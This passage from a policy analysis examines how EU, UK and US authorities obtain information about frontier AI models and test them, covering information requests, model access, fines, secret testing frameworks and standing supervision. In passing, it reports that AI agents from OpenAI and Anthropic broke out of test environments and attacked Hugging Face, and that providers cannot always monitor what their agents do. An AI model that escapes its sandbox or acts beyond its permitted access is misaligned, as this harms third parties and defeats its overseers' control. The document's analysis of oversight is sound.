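| Compliance dialogue | Ask questions and suggest improvements | Regular, since August 2025 |
| Written request (Article 91) | Demand documents and information | More than 30 companies |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Demand access to a model and test it | None |
| Measures (Article 93) | Have a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Penalise breaches, false or incomplete answers, and refusals | None |

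Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if written answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, without first sending a written request. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a breach. This power comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

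The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum fine in California is $1 million.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% for companies that don't answer a request or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for these cases. If it did, a company that had broken the rules could save money by refusing to answer.

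### What a request must state

When the European Commission requests information under Article 91 of the AI Act, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines. It can ask for documents that the Act already obliges a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

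The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request under the part of the Act that covers AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. Article 91, which covers the underlying models, makes no such exception. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had also told the European Parliament that answering would become mandatory in August.

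The rule against incomplete answers may be the most useful of these rules, because the threat of a fine gives companies a reason not to withhold anything. But whether an answer is incomplete depends on what the Office asked for. If it asks for examples of safety tests, a company can send its three best results without breaking any rule. A company asked for every test of a named model since 1 January, with dates and results, could be fined 3% of its turnover for leaving out a failed test.

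Providers file most of their documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what belongs there:

- notifications that a model has reached the systemic-risk category, and requests to reassess that status
- reports of serious incidents
- the safety frameworks and model reports that the code of practice requires
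- plans from companies that have not signed the code, explaining how they will comply with the Act

Under the implementing regulation, companies must also send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, the EU's most secure kind. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. If the file is unusable, contains malware or has a signature that officials can't verify, it doesn't count as received, and the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to correct the problem. Companies that want an extension must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

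The regulation also provides for real-time data sent through a software connection, with the Commission setting the method and duration. A live count of blocked actions by a company's AI agents, for example, would be harder to present favorably than a quarterly summary.

### As much access as an employee

The EU has a legal right of access, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to study the company's internal data, and California's experts stopped short of recommending such a right. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can demand a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. It can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it.

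The Commission must specify in each decision what kind of access it wants, on what terms and by when. It can also set a minimum connection speed. This matters because results often depend on how much testing the evaluators can do, and a slow connection could prevent them from finishing a long test. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluators' work.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without this power, a provider could read the evaluators' prompts, learn which dangers worry officials and train its next model to pass the same tests. But providers also use logs to detect theft, and a provider with no record of the tests would struggle to dispute the results. The regulation limits this power to what is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.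 The evaluators should keep a complete log of their own.

These powers give the Office access to the model, but Articles 91 and 92 don't let it enter a developer's premises or question staff. Charnock and colleagues argued that assessors need access to people and files as well as models. According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates the AI systems it supervises, which include products that developers build on their own models. On paper, officials could therefore interview staff about a chatbot more easily than about the model it runs on.

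People who work with model providers can still report possible violations themselves, through a secure online tool that the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for such a channel.

### Outside experts and business secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have worked on its evaluations before. It must also look at their contracts with the provider under examination, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert files a declaration of interests.

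Including contracts with other providers is sensible, because an evaluator paid by Google might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers. Christoph described qualified independent evaluators as scarce, and banning everyone with recent ties would leave even fewer. The regulation only requires the Commission to take such ties into account, so it could still appoint an organisation like METR, even though METR gets free use of developers' models. If it does, the Commission should publish the ties and explain why it accepted them.

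A provider may object to an expert, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria, if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert does not keep the provider's information secure.

Once the Commission has opened proceedings, it can ask a company to mark each business secret, justify each claim, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe what it removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can disclose even a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but the company gets a week to object and, if the decision goes against it, at least another week's notice before disclosure.

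Disclosure here is mostly to the company under investigation, which needs to see the evidence against it. This may include a competitor's documents. The company receives redacted copies, while its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file in confidence. These lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they later take a job with the company or a competitor, up to three years after the case ends.

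None of these rules gives the public a right to read anything, but they make it harder for a company to label everything a trade secret, because an official can require it to justify the label on each document.

A company that disputes the Commission's preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The page limit helps officials, who might otherwise have to search thousands of pages for the relevant one. But it does not apply to answers to requests for information under Article 91, so the Office has to prevent oversized replies by asking narrow questions.

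### The first requests

The Office used its new power within a month. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. The account on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the mistake.

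According to Mondaq, the Office sent two sets of requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer safety questions about how they protected their models from theft and tampering, used independent evaluators, and monitored models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Office also asked how much access the evaluators had received and what the company had done about the evaluators' recommendations. The question about recommendations is particularly useful because the answer can reveal a warning that the company ignored.

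The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. They had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with EU copyright law. Their silence prompted the requests, whereas officials could infer little from a company's silence on the OECD's voluntary questionnaire.

News reports often merged the two sets of requests, and some implied that more than 30 companies had to account for their safety practices. Mätzler describes the requests a little differently from Mondaq, as requests to model providers with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In both accounts, the safety questions were mainly for companies near the frontier.

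The Commission at first refused to name the recipients or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic and that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Reaching Chinese developers is an advantage over the OECD's questionnaire, which they cannot answer even voluntarily.

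The Commission could have been more open with little downside, because blank questions contain no trade secrets. Publishing them would let researchers point out what the Office had forgotten to ask and let other companies start keeping the right records. When the questions are standard for a whole group of companies, officials need not worry that publishing them will warn one company of a planned investigation.

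### What the Commission still did not know

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about that summer's breaches by their AI agents before the public learned of them, an official said in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, so officials did not have to rely on the news for the best-known cases.

Three months later, Virkkunen admitted to journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked a full picture of the incidents. She said it had received reports but wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The AI Office had sent both companies further questions on Friday 6 November. Officials had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Virkkunen did not identify those cases, so it is unclear whether any company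 had broken its duty to report.

Reports differ on when the Office first asked about the breaches. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites anonymous sources who said it was in October. Virkkunen described only the earlier request to the largest companies and the questions of 6 November, and KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) also counts two requests to each company. The October reports may refer to the August request, because Virkkunen revealed its recipients in October. The Office may also have sent a separate letter that month.

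According to KultureGeek, the Office also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and both replied on 24 November. Officials need a full list of incidents to see whether the problem is growing, and these questions fill the gap that single incident reports leave.

Virkkunen also said information is missing because the companies do not always know what their agents have been doing. This is harder to fix, since a binding request cannot produce evidence that nobody has collected. Article 101 covers incomplete answers only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company with poor monitoring could argue that it didn't know. The Commission could reply that failing to monitor thousands of agents is itself negligent. Its case would be stronger if it asked each company how it had searched for incidents and what share of its agents' activity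 the search covered.

By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, formal proceedings or a fine. On 4 December, Bloomberg quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some headlines in October had called the requests an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg noted that the proceedings could raise tensions with the US, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

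Opening proceedings may not lead to a quick result. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases ended in a fine during the first year, according to Christoph. The Commission is unlikely to run out of time in AI cases. It has five years to impose a fine, and each new information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases.

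### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The likely proceedings have a legal weakness because the models escaped during tests. Under a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024). Once a company puts the model on the market, the Act applies in full.

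In October, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that despite the exemption they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes over the Act.

The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it does little to prevent one. If the duties begin only when a model escapes, the company has no duty under the Act to build a secure test environment before then. Companies could also object that an escaped model has not been placed on the market in any ordinary sense.

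Virkkunen takes the wider view that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Parts of the Act support her. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if development were outside its remit. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 also requires them to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

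That argument is better than the official's because it concerns precautions the company should have taken before the test. The recital still counts against it, and a court may have to decide. The companies could also object that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them.

The dispute has not yet stopped the Office from collecting evidence, because both companies answered its questions. But a company could refuse by arguing that Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance, and that there is no compliance to assess if the Act does not cover the model. Such a refusal would be especially damaging for models that a company never sells. California at least requires summaries of the risks from using such models internally. The EU could settle the question by amending the Act to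 state that its safety duties cover unreleased models above a certain level of capability.

### Forty people in the safety unit

In 2026, the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

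A few dozen people can read replies from the frontier developers and write follow-up questions, but checking the replies takes far longer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of a single monitoring system at one company, so a full evaluation of several developers could occupy most of the unit. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

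Changes to the Act also gave the Office responsibility for AI systems that developers build on their own models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. These added duties could draw staff away from frontier models.

The Office does have outside help. In June, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, can alert the Office to a systemic risk or ask the Commission to send an information request. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, became the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission has also sought contractors for AI safety work, including one contract for evaluating AI agents.

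etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what providers told it. The Commission seems to recognise that written answers have limits. Until the environments are ready, the threat of an evaluation will probably worry companies less than the law suggests.

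The AI Office may make the best use of a small staff by checking a few answers thoroughly. It could pick one claim at random from each developer's reply and ask for the underlying records. Developers would have to get every claim right because they would not know which one the Office would check.

### The cost for small firms

Most small firms will never receive a request. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that makes only minor changes to someone else's model does not become a provider, and the tougher safety duties apply only to the most capable models. The August requests also separated the most capable models from the rest, so a small developer with no training-data summary did not have to describe its defences against weight theft.

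Small developers that count as providers have less protection. Releasing a model openly can exempt them from some documentation requirements, according to Arab48, but not from the copyright rules or the training-data summary. The recipients, who number more than 30, may therefore include small laboratories that release their models openly. A company whose model was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

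Besides writing the answer, a small firm has to find out whether the Act covers its model, collect records it may never have kept, and obtain a qualified electronic signature. Mätzler adds that the Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. His firm acts as one, so he has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but a company with ten employees would probably need some professional help.

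The maximum fine is the clearest problem. Article 101 sets it at 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every provider with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million limit. A firm with turnover of €2 million could be fined seven and a half times that amount. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that elsewhere in the Act, small firms and start-ups face whichever limit is lower. If Article 101 worked the same way, this firm's maximum fine would be €60,000.

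The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is very unlikely to demand €15 million from such a firm. The owner must still decide how much to spend on lawyers without knowing what a proportionate fine would be. A published scale of fines would help, but its lower limit should depend on spending on computation as well as sales. Otherwise, it would also protect a well-funded frontier developer with no product yet.

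According to Christoph, companies that have not signed the code can expect more information requests and will have to give more detail. That is reasonable for Meta, which chose not to sign, but harder on a small firm that had nobody free to study the code. The Office could offer such firms a short standard form instead.

Small firms that build products on a larger company's model can also benefit from the Office's powers. If they think the model's provider has broken the rules, they can complain to the Commission through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Many small firms told the UK government and the OECD that they could not answer questions about models they had bought. In the EU, a well-supported complaint can lead officials to put those questions to the supplier, which must answer.

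## Government testing of models before release in the UK and US

As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Office had never used its power to demand access to a model. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such power, but developers have let it test some of their newest models. US officials have also tested unreleased models, at first by agreement and then, from the summer of 2026, in circumstances that made it risky for a company to refuse.

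### What testers learn by using a model

A developer's report gives the results of tests the developer chose. Testers with access to the model can choose their own tests, repeat them and see where the model goes wrong. They can also give every company's models the same tests. The AI Security Institute has done this with hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model directly with earlier ones, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

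Test results depend on which version of a model the testers get. In June 2026 Anthropic had two related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that the two share a base but that Mythos will write code that exploits a security flaw if a user asks. Anthropic trained Fable to refuse such requests and put a separate filter in front of it to block malicious ones, he said.

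Testers who have access only to Fable can find out whether its safeguards work, but they will learn much less about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights. They therefore also need a version without safeguards. They need enough time and tokens for long tasks, and access to the text of the model's reasoning, which can help show whether the model failed at a task or declined to try.

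### The UK's test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access and described its tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

In the simpler tests, Mythos Preview had to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

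These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. The institute therefore also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network whose takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to do so, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Results kept improving with more tokens up to the limit, so an attacker who used more would probably do better.

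Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A regulator that knew only that the model had failed might have mistakenly drawn that conclusion.

The institute also acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that its tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

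Ten attempts are also too few to prove that a model is safe, even if it fails them all. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail all ten in about 6% of such tests.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the improvement on The Last Ones may have been partly luck. The Cooling Tower result is firmer, because a single success proves that a model can do it. The failure in April was out of date as evidence a month later, so testers need access to each important new version.

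### Access on the company's terms

The institute did not say in its April report whether Anthropic had read a draft or could ask for changes. A company that sees a draft can correct mistakes and point out details that would help attackers. But it could also press for a milder conclusion, and the institute needs the company's goodwill to test its next model.

The institute could remove the doubt by publishing its standard terms. Under these terms, a company might have five working days to flag errors and confidential information, but no say over the findings. Each report could list the changes made in response.

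Voluntary access also affects which tests take place. Stamos thought Anthropic had played up Mythos as spectacularly better than every other model. A government finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking can be useful publicity for a company that sells to cybersecurity teams, but the company has less reason to invite a test that might embarrass it. The institute could reveal this selection by publishing a list of every model it asked to test and how the developer replied.

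### Why the EU had to wait

In May, the European Commission still had no access to Mythos after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question.

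Anthropic may not have been the only cause of the delay. The Commission had not decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would use OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no details of how officials would keep it secure. A developer can reasonably hesitate to give a dangerous model to a body that has not settled these questions. The UK institute, by contrast, had tests ready and staff who had run them for years.

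The European Commission can now demand access to models, but it still has to build the expertise to test them. The UK already has the experts but cannot compel a developer to give them access.

### From a compulsory survey to voluntary tests

The US has tried both compulsion and cooperation, and changed course several times.

| Arrangement | Could a developer refuse? | What the public could see |
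|---|---|---|
| Survey under the Defense Production Act, January 2024 to January 2025 | No | That it existed, but not which companies it covered |
| Testing agreements with the Commerce Department, since 2024 | Yes | Which companies had agreed |
| Executive order on early access, June 2026 | Yes, on paper | The order, but not the framework that implements it |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Mainly what Anthropic disclosed about it |

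In January 2024, the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to report key information about their models, including the results of safety tests, before release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defence. Industry groups objected that a government review would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*. The department would not name the companies covered, so outsiders could not tell if one failed to report.

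The survey collected information about models but gave officials no right to test them. It also depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration revoked on its first day in office, according to an article on Mondaq. The new president could end the survey by signing an order, but if Congress had written the duty to respond into a separate law, he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

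Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily offered their models for testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does the testing. It looks mainly for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

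CAISI has been fairly open about its findings on Chinese models, but the US government's reviews of unreleased American models have been much harder for the public to follow. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, comparable to a US model released about six months earlier. Both findings appear in National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. GLM-5.2 has downloadable weights, so CAISI could test it without asking its developer for permission or promising confidentiality.

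### The June 2026 order

Mythos changed the administration's attitude to testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

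Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access and help choose "trusted partners" who may use the model before others.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but officials may see a model well before then. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU code gives as enough for most tests, but the order sets no minimum.

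The order also defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements.

According to the order, none of this authorises compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the order could not have authorised it anyway, because it does not invoke any law that would allow licensing, and courts would quickly block an attempt. Ten days later, however, the administration used a different law to take two models off the market.

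### Ninety minutes' notice

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required export licences before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the US or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and did so by disabling both models for every customer.

A second letter on 26 June restored access for certain trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review. The government published none of this in the Federal Register, where US agencies normally announce rules.

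Anthropic said the first letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Stamos and other security experts urged the government to reverse the decision, arguing that these models were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but not uniquely good. Stamos works for an AI security start-up, which may benefit from access to such models. The extra safeguards suggest that officials thought users could get past Fable's protections too easily, but the public cannot tell whether a test had shown this. The UK institute's report on Mythos Preview, by contrast, contains enough detail for the experts and the government to debate the same numbers.

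OpenAI's next release followed a similar pattern without a formal order. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes both events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that no company could treat the programme as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

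*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports technological progress, reached much the same conclusion about licensing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the "almost vibes-based system" for approving models on officials who had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts they needed, according to PYMNTS.

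The threat of a ban will probably make companies more willing to hand over their models, but it may also make them less frank. A developer that does not know which results would trigger a ban has reason to search less thoroughly for problems before officials test its model, and to disclose little about those it finds. A published threshold would reduce this worry by showing developers which results could lead to a restriction.

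### Sixty pages withheld

The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed invited companies three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish the text and that companies without an invitation learned nothing about its contents.

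The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports that, according to Axios's sources, the framework covers closed models but exempts open-source ones, and the models stay in secure environments during the review. If they are right, the exemption is a serious gap, because a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

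Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to release the key documents.

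The refusal came with a list of what the government was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. There were 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself takes up seven pages and carries the date 31 July.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

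The 28 messages on the list show that officials were deciding which organisations could use new models early. If a draft order is the only record on legal authority, that supports Just Security's point that the framework is not based on a specific law.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

The government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited confidential business information and legal advice. Some secrecy is necessary, because a developer that saw the test tasks could train its model to pass them, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it.

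But the order treats the tests and the framework separately and requires only the testing process to be classified. The framework is meant to cover matters such as access, confidentiality and the choice of partners, and a seven-page document on these subjects is unlikely to contain the test tasks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one while withholding anything useful to an attacker. The UK institute has already published the design, results and limits of its tests of Mythos Preview.

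Even a good result is less informative when the test method is hidden. In the earlier example, where one model in five was dangerous, a pass lowered the chance that a model was dangerous to about 12% if the test caught half of all dangerous models, but only to about 19% if it caught one in ten. An outsider who cannot see the test and thinks these two detection rates are equally likely would put the chance at about 16%.

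That calculation holds only if the outsider knows the model passed. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". His statement shows that a review happened, but not whether it found problems. If another developer says nothing about a review, outsiders cannot tell whether its model did badly or was never reviewed.

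Officials themselves know more, and the evidence may help them patch government systems or warn a developer privately. But no independent researcher can check whether their tests are sound, which matters if Khan is right that the government lacked experts. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose the early access its work depends on. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces should not count as independent sources.

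### Firms that cannot see the terms

A small developer may not know whether its next model is covered. It can ask, but it would have to enter a process whose terms it has not read, and it is unlikely to employ anyone with the security clearance to discuss classified tests. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the August briefing would stay away for this reason. The government would then get less evidence, mostly from companies it already knew.

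The most detailed evidence on small firms concerns those that build on other companies' models. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting software for lawyers and had sued the government over the June ban. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's case, he described losing access to Fable for 18 days in the middle of four large projects. He then had to consider moving some of Legion's few engineers from new products to backup systems, without knowing whether another ban was likely. Legion's other developers are in Canada, so a rule against foreign users could also affect whom it hires.

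Rothrock complained that a company can plan around strict rules if it can read them, but did not oppose careful reviews of powerful models.

Tom Chavez, who founds and invests in AI start-ups, expects secrecy to favour established companies. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) pointed out that about 100 organisations regained access to one of Anthropic's models before everyone else. Outsiders could not see how officials chose them, and a new company has no government-relations staff to find out. Large companies had the same advantage at EPA and in the drafting of the EU code, but here it determined who could use a product as well as who could comment on a rule.

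Both statements supported one side of a lawsuit. Neither man could name a competitor that had gained from the list, and Chavez did not identify an investment that had fallen through. Still, the government could answer much of their complaint by publishing the criteria for trusted partners and letting any company apply, so that a firm that did not qualify would at least know why.

### Standing supervision

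Tests before release can also miss risks from a developer's internal use of a model, and better publicity would not fix this. A developer may use a model internally for months before offering it to testers, or may never release it. Regulators in banking and nuclear power deal with continuous risks by watching companies continuously. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, and in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank groups.

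Peter Wills proposes something similar for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an article for the research organisation GovAI. Wills describes supervision as combining broad powers to gather information with the discretion to act on it. A law would forbid companies from doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless they accepted supervision.

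Supervisors would start with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. If they found a problem, they could give informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

Wills sees flexibility as the main benefit. Nobody yet knows which AI risks will prove most serious, so detailed rules may soon be out of date. Supervisors could start with light oversight, build expertise and become stricter if they found evidence of danger. They could also learn about model abilities a company had noticed but not announced, and how it used its own models. Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives officials access to a model, but a supervisor could also ask the people who built it why they trusted a particular safeguard.

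A company that must fill in the same four fields on a standard form every time can learn to write them well. It has less chance to prepare if a supervisor may ask on any day for the previous week's monitoring logs.

With teams as large as the Federal Reserve's, supervising five frontier developers would take 75 to 100 people, about twice the number in the EU's AI safety unit. That is affordable for so few companies, especially if they pay for it, as New York's law already requires large developers to do, but it would not be for hundreds. The threshold for supervision is also difficult to set, since one based on computation, like those in California and New York, can miss very capable models.

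Access also creates a security risk, because thieves could target the supervisors instead of the developer. Supervisors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and never taking a copy of the weights.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and where the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets both conditions. The argument is strong for internal use of models, because outside tests and occasional reports miss most of what happens there, but weaker for released models, because a legal right to test them would deal with much of the problem.

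### When supervisors share the company's view

Supervision increases the risk of regulatory capture. Officials who spend years with a single company hear its explanations every week, come to respect its staff and may start to see risks as the company does. Some may hope for a much better-paid job there. Capture is particularly dangerous when officials can decide for themselves how strict to be. Wills acknowledges that the gap in pay and technical knowledge between AI companies and governments increases the danger.

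The proposed remedies come mostly from banking and nuclear power. Wills's full paper lists, among others:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised
- examining one issue at several companies at once
- having other organisations review the supervisors' work
- hiring people with different views, and giving someone the job of arguing the opposite case

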